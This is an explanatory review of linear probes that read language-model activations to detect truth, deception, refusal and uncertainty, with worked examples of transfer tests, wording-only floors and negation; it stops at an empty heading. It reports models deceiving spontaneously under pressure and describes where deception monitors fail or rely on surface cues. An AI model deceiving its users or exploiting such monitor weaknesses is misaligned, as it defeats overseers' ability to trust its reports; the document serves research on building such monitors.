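# Which Safety-Relevant Properties Have Domain-General Representations Inside Language Models

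## Probes, domains and what "domain-general" means

A large language model is a neural network that reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and predicts the next one. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which contain information about the text that never appears in the output. A linear probe is a simple classifier that extracts one piece of this information, such as whether a sentence is false or whether the model is about to refuse a request, by taking a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers use probes to study how models work, and hope to use them as monitors that run alongside a model with little extra compute and flag lies or mistakes that are not evident from its written output.

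Developers have to train such a monitor on examples that people can label, such as simple facts and staged lies, and then use it on cases nobody has seen. For deception, the two kinds of cases differ greatly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers still lack the clear-cut examples of strategic deception they would need even to test a detector. Whether a probe works on new kinds of cases depends on the model's internals. If the model represents falsehood the same way in statements about geography and in a misleading progress report, a probe trained on geography has a chance of catching the report. Smith and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with an imaginary model that is only a giant lookup table of stored answers. Some of the answers may be lies, but the table's storage codes follow no pattern that distinguishes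 them, so a classifier trained on some of the lies could not find the rest.

Real language models presumably fall somewhere between these cases, and they may fall in different places for different properties.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Every layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds its result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token the residual stream. With normalisation steps left out, the stream at one token after layer $\ell$ is

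$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \Delta h^{(k)}$$

where $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector and $\Delta h^{(k)}$ is whatever layer $k$ adds. Part of each addition comes from attention, which copies information from earlier tokens, and part from a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that the stream is the only channel through which these components communicate. If a later layer makes use of the fact that a sentence is false, that fact has to pass through the stream, which is why most probes read from it.

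The vectors contain 3,584 numbers per token in Qwen 2.5 7B and 8,192 in Llama 3.3 70B. Single entries have no special status because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole space and adjust the layers to match without changing what the model does. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are arrows in this space, and for subspaces, which contain all the combinations of a few directions. Different layers can write to different subspaces without interfering with one another, and what they write stays there until a later layer removes it. A model thus has enough room to store "false" along a single direction shared by all subjects, or along a separate direction for each subject.

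### Two recipes for a probe

Both standard recipes start from two sets of activations, one from examples that have the property and one from examples that lack it. The sets should differ in as little else as possible. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) built a deception probe from 306 true facts. Each fact appeared once after an instruction telling the model it was an honest assistant and once after an instruction telling it that it was a deceptive one. The last five words of every fact were cut ("The planet Pluto was reclassified as ..."), so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. The probe used only the activations on the truncated fact. If it had also used those on the instruction, it could have scored perfectly by detecting the word "deceptive".

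The first recipe is the difference of means. It needs no training beyond two averages:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ and $\mu^{-}$ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, respectively. The probe's score for a new activation $x$ is the dot product $\theta^{\top}x$.

Logistic regression, the second recipe, searches for the weights that best separate the two sets. Each example $x_i$ carries a label $y_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and gets a margin $m_i = y_i(\theta^{\top}x_i + b)$, which is positive when the probe puts the example on the correct side. The recipe picks the weights $\theta$ and the offset $b$ that minimise

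$$\operatorname{mean}_i\,\ln\bigl(1+\exp(-m_i)\bigr)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert\theta\rVert^{2}$$

The first term grows when an example lands on the wrong side of the boundary, or on the right side but too close to it. The second term penalizes large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set.

Difference of means and logistic regression can find different directions even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. As an invented example, suppose activations have only two entries. The model writes truth along $(1, 0)$, with strength $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones. It writes an unrelated feature, such as the formality of the wording, along $(1, 1)$, with a strength from $-2$ to $2$. Formality averages out, so the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$, the truth direction. But this direction is a mediocre classifier,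 because a formal false statement can outscore an informal true one. Logistic regression finds a direction close to $(1, -1)$, which cancels formality and classifies every statement correctly. However, adding $(1, -1)$ to an activation raises truth by 2 and also lowers formality by 1.

This matters for steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations or remove it to see whether behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark trained difference-of-means and logistic regression probes on statements about cities, then used them to try to make LLaMA-2-13B treat false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On a scale where 1 means complete success, difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55. Bajwa and Poesio found that for deception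 on Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was better at detecting and difference of means was better at steering, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, or agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Neither method is best for every purpose, so a comparison between domains should use the same method throughout.

It should also keep the probe's layer and choice of tokens fixed. A model has dozens of layers and a sentence has many tokens, so researchers have to choose a layer and either use one token, often the last, or average over several.

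### AUROC and cosine similarity

The usual grade for a probe is its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\left(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\right)$$

If a probe scores three lies at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two honest answers at 0.5 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six lie–honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe detects a real difference between lies and honest answers but ranks them backwards.

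AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks examples, which makes it convenient for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. But a monitor also needs a threshold for flagging examples, and AUROC doesn't show whether a threshold set in one domain will work in another. A probe can rank examples well in a new domain even though all its scores there have shifted, so that the old threshold flags everything or nothing.

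Cosine similarity compares two probes directly, without any test examples:

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A^{\top}\theta_B}{\lVert\theta_A\rVert\,\lVert\theta_B\rVert}$$

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and $-1$ when they are opposite. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to right angles. With 8,192 entries, the typical cosine has a magnitude of around 0.01. A cosine of 0.4 between two probes is therefore weak agreement, but far more than expected by chance.

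Cosine similarity can understate how much two probes have in common. The two directions in the invented example, $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -1)$, have a cosine of only 0.71, even though they come from the same data and concern the same property. A more serious problem is that activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its data effectively fill fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Plain cosine similarity counts all dimensions equally, so disagreement in the thousands that barely vary can hide agreement in the few that affect scores. When the researchers weighted each direction by how much the test data vary along it, the similarity between two probes explained 98% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's domain, compared with 56% for plain cosine similarity.

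### Five properties that are easy to confuse

**Truth** is a property of a statement. "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" is false regardless of who writes it or why. Marks and Tegmark restrict the term to declarative factual sentences and distinguish it from following instructions. If a user asks for a wrong answer and the model writes "Paris is in Egypt", the model has followed the instruction, but the statement is still false.

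**Deception** is a property of the speaker. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires both an intention and a matching behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker notion that doesn't require intention. It looks for "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that the model believes to be false. Such a statement can be true if the model's belief is mistaken.

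Both notions depend on the word "belief", which is hard to define for a language model. Smith and colleagues use it pragmatically, saying that a model has a belief to the extent that ascribing the belief helps predict what the model does. Role-play complicates even this definition, because it is unclear whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it says "the Earth is flat". In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count this as a lie because they judge the model's statements against what it consistently says in its ordinary role as an assistant. Other researchers could reasonably decide otherwise, and their probes would then be trained on different labels.

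A reply counts as a **refusal** if the model declines the request, whether or not the request deserved it. Turning down a harmless question because it resembles a dangerous one is still a refusal, usually called over-refusal.

**Uncertainty** concerns how likely the model's own answer is to be right. To train a probe for it, researchers have the model answer many questions and mark each answer against a key. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) uses this method. The labels apply only to the model that gave the answers, since another model may get different questions wrong.

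**Error detection** concerns faults in existing work, such as a dropped minus sign in a calculation. A model may be unsure of its final answer even though every line so far is correct, or remain fully confident after a wrong one.

One false sentence, "Sydney is the capital of Australia", can illustrate how falsehood, deception and uncertainty come apart:

| Who writes the sentence | False? | Deceptive? | Uncertain? |
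|---|---|---|---|
| A model that has the fact wrong and gives the same answer every time | Yes | No | No |
| A model that wavers between Sydney and Canberra and lands on Sydney | Yes | No | Yes |
| A model that always says Canberra when asked plainly, but misleads a quiz rival | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row has experimental support. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models rate how likely their own answers were to be correct and, separately, how firmly they could defend them. On a set of ethical dilemmas, instructing one of the models, Qwen3-32B, to answer falsely lowered its correctness rating by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, to below 0.15. A rating that low looks much more like confidence that the answer was wrong than like doubt. The firmness rating fell less. These ratings are self-reports, so they don't establish what the activations contain, but they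 suggest that a probe for doubt would be a poor lie detector.

The labels don't separate these cases as cleanly as the table does. An answer key marks all three Sydney answers as wrong, so a probe trained to predict wrong answers could learn to detect ignorance, wavering or deceit, depending on which is most common in its training set. Von Klinski and colleagues found this kind of confusion in earlier probes. They built three tests that separate truth from something that usually accompanies it, such as compliance with an instruction, and each of the eight probes they examined failed at least one.

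### What can change between domains

A domain is a set of examples that share a subject, task format, language or kind of situation. A property is domain-general in a model when one direction identifies it across domains, including domains not used to find the direction. It is domain-specific when the direction that works in one domain fails in others. A model can have both general and domain-specific directions for the same property, as Ying and colleagues argue for truth, so one failed transfer does not rule out a general direction.

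What a probe's transfer shows depends on what changed between training and test. The mildest change is usually in subject matter, as when a probe is trained on statements about cities and tested on statements about companies. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model transferred between subjects such as geography and science with an AUROC of 1.0 in all six pairings. But the lies in every subject followed the same template, and the probe may have learned the template. The result therefore supports only the narrow claim that the probe generalises across subjects.

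**Task format** covers the form of the text and the kind of work it requires. It changes, for example, between a plain statement and its negation, or between a trivia question and a word problem. Format often changes together with subject. Azizian and colleagues found that uncertainty probes transferred between sets of trivia questions but not from trivia to mathematics. Mathematics questions differ from trivia in both their subject and how the model arrives at an answer, so we can't tell from the failure alone which difference was responsible.

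**Language** means the language the text is written in. An English sentence about what a Spanish word means still counts as English, so it tests a probe only on a new subject.

The **kind of lie or refusal** can change while the subject and language stay the same. Ying and colleagues separate statements that are true by definition ("A triangle has three sides") from empirical, logical, fictional and ethical ones. They also include flattery of a user's wrong opinion and a setting where the user has asked for falsehoods, so a true statement goes against the request. Refusals also differ in kind, since a model may decline to help with a weapon or to give a medical diagnosis.

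Finally, behaviour can be **instructed or spontaneous**. Telling a model to lie is the easiest way to collect lies, but these lies are the least like the ones that worry people. On the ethical dilemmas of Asad and colleagues, three models deceived in at most 1% of answers without being told to, and in 64% to 100% when instructed to give a falsehood. On another benchmark, where scenarios put the model under pressure or give it conflicting motives, the same models deceived in 11% to 57% of answers without such an instruction. A probe trained on instructed lies may have learned to recognise obedience to an odd request, which would not help it detect spontaneous lies.

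### Which models the evidence comes from

Probing requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. Nearly all the evidence comes from such models with about 1 to 70 billion parameters, many of them from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, though Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained probes on Qwen3.5-397B. Model size could well affect how general the representations are. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was the reverse of the one for "smaller than" statements, while in the 70-billion-parameter version the two directions aligned. Larger models may therefore have more general representations than most published tests can reveal, but a trend within one model family from 2023 is weak evidence about today's largest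 systems.

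## What a transfer test shows and what it does not

Researchers usually present transfer results as a matrix, with a row for each domain they trained a probe on and a column for each domain they tested it on. The diagonal shows how well each probe does on new examples from its own domain, and the other cells show how well it does on each of the other domains. Readers cannot safely infer a shared representation from a high transfer score or separate representations from a low one, as some small invented examples show.

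### A failed transfer can hide a shared direction

For each domain $d$, let $\delta_d$ be the difference of means between true and false statements, which also serves as that domain's probe. In domain B, the gap between the average scores that A's probe gives to true and false statements is

$$\delta_A^{\top}\delta_B$$

If examples spread symmetrically around their averages, a positive gap means an AUROC above 0.5, a gap of zero means chance performance, and a negative gap means the probe ranks statements backwards.

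Suppose activations have two entries, and the difference is $(1, 3)$ in A and $(1, -3)$ in B. The first entry tracks truth in both domains. The second tracks a surface feature such as sentence length, because true statements happen to be longer in A and shorter in B. A's probe then has a gap of $1 \times 1 + 3 \times (-3) = -8$ in B, so it does worse than guessing. The cosine between the two probes is $-0.8$, as if the model represented truth in nearly opposite ways in the two domains. Yet the average of the two directions is $(1, 0)$, which works in both. It also works in a third domain, C, where the difference is $(1, 2)$:

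| Probe | Gap in A | Gap in B | Gap in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A: $(1, 3)$ | 10 | −8 | 7 |
| Trained on B: $(1, -3)$ | −8 | 10 | −5 |
| Average of A and B: $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More examples from A would not improve A's difference-of-means probe, because length and truth are correlated in A. A failed pairwise transfer therefore doesn't show that there is no shared direction.

Something similar may happen with real deception probes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) removed the direction that distinguishes instructed from spontaneous settings, and the cosine between the deception directions for the two settings rose. Removing the second entry in the example would also raise the cosine, from $-0.8$ to 1. Transfer between the two settings was asymmetric, so a transfer matrix needs both cells for each pair of domains.

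### A joint probe can succeed with nothing shared

Now suppose activations have three entries and each domain uses a different one. The differences are $(1, 0, 0)$ in A, $(0, 1, 0)$ in B and $(0, 0, 1)$ in C.

| Probe | Gap in A | Gap in B | Gap in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A: $(1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on B: $(0, 1, 0)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on A and B: $(½, ½, 0)$ | ½ | ½ | 0 |

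A probe trained on domain A performs at chance on domain B. A probe trained on both A and B works on new examples from each, even though the two domains have nothing in common, but it performs at chance on domain C. Adding C to the training set would produce a probe that works in all three domains and fails in a fourth.

This kind of success is easy when activations are high-dimensional. If the differences $\delta_d$ in $K$ domains are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others, then some direction $\theta$ satisfies $\theta^{\top}\delta_d = 1$ in every domain. Ten domains give only ten such conditions, while a probe on Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 weights. The task is harder in practice because examples vary around their averages, but a joint probe that does well is still weak evidence of a shared direction.

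Ying and colleagues found that probes for plain true and false statements barely beat chance on sycophantic lies (AUROC about 0.55), and they rightly say that a general direction could still exist. They then trained one probe on all their domains, found that it worked well on all of them, and took this as confirmation that a general direction does exist. This doesn't follow, because the probe's direction could be a sum of domain-specific ones, a possibility they raise themselves. They do also have evidence from experiments that erase directions. For uncertainty, Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven of their tasks did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes, as one would expect if the directions were separate.

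### Leaving a domain out

The held-out-domain test distinguishes the two examples. Researchers train on every domain except $D_i$, test on $D_i$, and repeat this for each domain in turn:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{AUROC}\left(\theta_{-i},\, D_i\right)$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ is the probe trained without $D_i$. With A and B as training domains and C left out, the probe has a gap of 1 where truth has a shared entry and a gap of 0 where each domain has its own.

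A pass is more informative than a failure. In the first example, training on A and C gives the average direction $(1, 2.5)$, since true statements are longer in both. The gap along this direction in B is $1 - 7.5 = -6.5$, so the test fails even though the shared entry is present. For the surface features to cancel out, the training domains have to differ enough.

Probes for malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful material and hidden instructions that hijack a model, show how much the choice of test matters. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) assembled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, which holds back some examples from every dataset, a joint probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When whole datasets were held out, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

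One reason is that many datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the source dataset from the raw activations 89% of the time. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the drop was 12.5 points on datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. An AUROC of 0.912 is far above chance, so the probes learned something that carries over to new datasets.

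The average can also hide large differences between datasets. *Latent Undertow* (2026) ran the same kind of test on 29 datasets. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 between held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 between the folds of ordinary cross-validation. With that much variation, a good result on one held-out domain is weak evidence of a good result on another.

### When the wording gives the answer away

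A probe can also pass a held-out-domain test by relying on a shortcut that appears in both the training domains and the held-out one. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found this problem in question answering, where the datasets used to test generalisation shared many of the shortcuts in the training data.

Probes for harmful requests can rely heavily on such cues, as *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found. One of its probes, on Llama-3.1-8B, correctly classified 99.5% of the harmful requests in a standard dataset. The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent while keeping the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probe classified only 20.6% of these harmless requests correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. Accuracy rose to 96% after GPT-4o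 rephrased them so that they no longer resembled the originals. The probe had learned the dataset's phrasing, but this doesn't show that the model has no representation of harm, because nothing in the training data forced the probe to separate harm from phrasing.

An early safeguard against misleading probe scores came from research on grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worried that a probe might learn a task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising words. The measure of interest is selectivity:

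$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore poor evidence about what ELMo represents, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

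*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that fixed random labels remove the ambiguity of real language and may make the control task trivial. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when its probes used a random model instead of a trained one, so the control measures the representation as well as the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, nonetheless treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That is too strong an inference for safety probes, because a wording cue that correlates with the real labels raises accuracy on the real task but not on the control task. A probe that relies on the cue would also be highly selective.

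A wording-only floor addresses this problem directly. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes training a simple classifier on the text alone, using counts of short sequences of words and characters, with the same training and test sets as the probe. Its score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, and the probe's result can then be expressed as a share of the distance between them:

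$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For a transfer test, the text classifier trains on the source domain and runs unchanged on the target. Garg applied this to the difference-of-means truth probes that Marks and Tegmark had published for LLaMA-2. The figures are accuracies, with 0.50 as chance:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording-only floor | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
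|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In both transfers to translations, the probes were almost always right about the Spanish vocabulary, whereas what the text classifier had learned about numbers or cities did not help it. With the ceiling set to 1, the probes trained on number comparisons cover 94% of the distance from the floor to the ceiling.

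The floor is 0.00 because the wording cue reverses. A "larger than" statement that opens with a big number is usually true, so a text classifier can get 99% of these statements right without comparing the numbers. A "smaller than" statement with the same opening is usually false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right 7% of the time, about as expected if it had also learned the number cue. The reversed truth direction that Marks and Tegmark found in this model may therefore reflect number words more than truth, much like sentence length in the invented example. The larger model's 0.55 is above the floor but barely above chance, and on negated cities the larger model did much worse than the smaller one. Since these are accuracies, scores near 0.5 could also come from a useful direction with a badly placed threshold.

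Other published probes fare worse. Garg also examined probes that infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation with Llama-2-Chat. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but the text classifier scored 0.92 to 0.98. The classifier also transferred, scoring 0.76 to 0.90 when trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. The model may well represent its user, but these scores can't show that it does. A better text classifier could raise the floors, so they are best treated as minimum estimates of how much the wording reveals.

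Probes can detect harmful requests better than a text classifier does, though sometimes only slightly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) used XSTest, a dataset that includes safe prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Probes on four model families had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for a text classifier. On a second dataset not used in training, the probes had AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the classifier, so the weakest probe was only 0.03 better.

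For deception and related behaviours, the size of the wording problem depends on the task. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that text classifiers detected sycophantic answers with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, only 0.01 to 0.08 below the activation probes. By contrast, *The Point of No Return* (2026) reports that text classifiers performed near chance at predicting the point at which a model's written reasoning commits it to deceiving, while activations contained a useful signal.

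Probes can also respond to cues that honest and deceptive text share. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind misalignment research, tested deception probes on sarcasm, openly requested wrong answers and translations of someone else's lie. The probes often flagged these as deceptive. This is a serious fault if a probe is meant to detect intent to deceive, but less serious if it is meant to detect false statements, since much of this text is false.

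### Whether the model uses the direction

A probe that passes a held-out-domain test and scores above its floor shows that the property is decodable. Testing whether the model uses the probe's direction when it produces an answer requires steering.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, which represents an activation vector using a few features from a large learned dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

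Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% to 27% of the model's answers, depending on the number removed. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, when the researchers ranked the features on one half of the data and removed them on the other. So the probe's direction contained something that the model uses, mixed with a good deal that it hardly uses. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", regardless of which answer was correct, so the flips didn't make the model more honest.

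Steering can't replace the held-out-domain test, because adding a single vector might change answers in two domains that share no truth direction. In the example where each domain has its own entry, adding $(½, ½, 0)$ to the activations would push statements in A along A's truth direction and statements in B along B's.

Ying and colleagues' results suggest that a direction can detect truth without steering the model toward it. They steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Domain-specific truth directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The model may not use the general direction, though a monitor still could. But the researchers also note that all the test questions were factual, while the general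 direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy. If the model does use one truth direction everywhere, steering along it should change answers about facts, fiction and ethics, as well as answers to a user with a mistaken opinion, and a test of factual recall covers only the first of these.

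## Truth of stated facts: transfer across subjects, negation and format

The evidence that a language model has one truth direction comes largely from simple factual sentences. Probes trained on some subjects worked on others, but failed when the word "not" was added. Researchers fixed most of these failures by also training on negated sentences. They have since tried questions and conversations, with less complete success.

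### New subjects

One reason to expect a language model to track truth is that doing so can help it predict text, as Azaria and Mitchell argued in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). If a text says that the sun orbits the Earth, the next sentence may well call this a misconception, whereas a correct statement leads more naturally to the other planets. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a toy one-layer transformer on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly.

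Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six subjects, trained a classifier (a small neural network rather than a linear probe) on five subjects and tested it on the sixth. Its average accuracy was 83% on Llama-2-7B, ranging from 92% for cities to 69% for chemical elements, and 71% on OPT-6.7B, an older model. Both averages come from whichever of five layers did best on the test data, so they are somewhat inflated. Still, the same classifier reached only 54% on the activations of BERT, an earlier and much smaller language model, which suggests that the wording alone did little to reveal which sentences were true. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the models had learned less about chemistry than about cities, and a probe can't detect a falsehood when the model lacks the information to identify it.

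The classifier did worse on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. At the best layer, its accuracy was 64%, although its AUROC was 0.76. Part of the problem was that the 0.5 threshold was too low, so the classifier called too many sentences true. Raising the threshold to about 0.88 increased accuracy to 71%.

### The word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these classifiers on LLaMA 30B and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, classifiers that had scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts scored 37% to 41% on the negated versions. This is worse than guessing, as if the "not" often had no effect on their output.

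Adding some negated sentences to the training set helped only a little. The new classifiers were trained on the affirmative version of every test sentence and on negated statements about companies, but still got only 53% to 60% of the negated facts right. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifiers had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. That is plausible, but only 550 of more than 16,000 training sentences contained a negation, so a classifier could also do well in training while getting nearly all the negated ones wrong.

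Marks and Tegmark proposed a candidate for the misleading feature, which they called "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it isn't. The probability of a sentence can mislead in a similar way. The probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to statements about cities had a correlation of 0.85 with their truth, but for the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model gave France the highest probability of any country.

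"The Geometry of Truth" tested whether truth probes only measure probability by training other probes on nonfactual text with likely or unlikely endings. These probes did well on statements about Spanish translations, where true statements are also the probable ones, but worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict. So probability can't be the whole explanation. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as we would expect if the opposites cancel a misleading feature. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements also improved transfer to sentences that had nothing to do with numbers.

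### A second direction that flips with negation

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this explanation into a formula. They worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B and read the residual stream at the full stop of each sentence. Their data covered six subjects, each in an affirmative and a negated version. They approximated the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$a_{ij} \approx \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

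Here $\mu_i$ is the dataset's average activation, $\tau_{ij}$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and $p_i$ is $+1$ for affirmative statements and $-1$ for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ is the general truth direction, which points from false to true in both affirmative and negated statements. The vector $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones, because $p_i$ reverses its sign. The researchers estimated both vectors by least squares, choosing the pair that best reproduced the measured activations.

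Suppose, with invented numbers, that $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$, and that activations are measured relative to the dataset average. "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'" is true and affirmative, so its activation is $(1, 0) + (0, 2) = (1, 2)$. "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is true and negated, so its activation is $(1, 0) - (0, 2) = (1, -2)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements points along $t_G + t_P = (1, 2)$. It gives the first sentence a score of $1 + 4 = 5$ and the second a score of $1 - 4 = -3$, so it classifies the second as false. A probe along $t_G$ gives both sentences a score of 1.

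| Statement | True? | Activation | Affirmative-only probe | Probe along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "uno" means "one" | Yes | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| "dos" means "enemy" | No | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| "dos" does not mean "enemy" | Yes | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| "uno" does not mean "one" | No | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The formula also predicts when an affirmative-only probe will fail. The difference between the average true and false activations is $2(t_G + t_P)$ for affirmative statements and $2(t_G - t_P)$ for negated ones. A difference-of-means probe trained on the affirmative statements therefore has a gap on the negated ones of

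$$4\left(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe does worse than chance if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, performs at chance if the two are equally long, and works if $t_G$ is longer. This fits a pattern that Marks and Tegmark had seen in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, at right angles in later ones, and aligned in still later ones. This pattern would appear if $t_G$ grew relative to $t_P$ from layer to layer.

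When Bürger and colleagues left one subject out of training, $t_G$ separated true from false statements about it, both affirmative and negated. As the formula implies, $t_P$ did well on the affirmative statements but misclassified nearly all the negated ones. A classifier built on $t_G$ was 93.9% accurate on held-out subjects. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements scored 94.5%, so the mixture was enough for transfer to new subjects without the formula.

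The formula helped more when the kind of text changed. On sentences that joined two claims with "and" or "or", which neither method's training data included, the $t_G$ classifier scored 75.1% and logistic regression 70.2%. Both were also tested on the model's own replies in role-plays, some of which gave it a reason to lie, such as hiding termites from a house buyer. The $t_G$ classifier scored 95% and logistic regression 79%, though on only 104 replies.

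A truth direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones would span the same plane, so the formula alone doesn't show that $t_G$ is more than their average. The best evidence that it is more comes from number comparisons such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two". True comparisons separate from false ones along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$, as though the statements were neither affirmative nor negated.

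The two directions don't capture everything. With both removed from the training activations, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but what it learned didn't transfer. Adding "and" sentences to the training set restored some transfer to other "and" and "or" sentences, so the activations contain at least a little more shared structure.

The method also works on a more recent model, Qwen3-32B. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted $t_G$ on it using statements about cities and Spanish words, with their negations, and got an AUROC of 1.0 within each kind. On 200 other statements, the AUROC ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 across 15 models, and fine-tuning did not degrade the probe. However, this is not enough for a monitor, because at a threshold that kept false positives at 1%, the probe typically found only half of the positive cases.

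### Larger and more capable models

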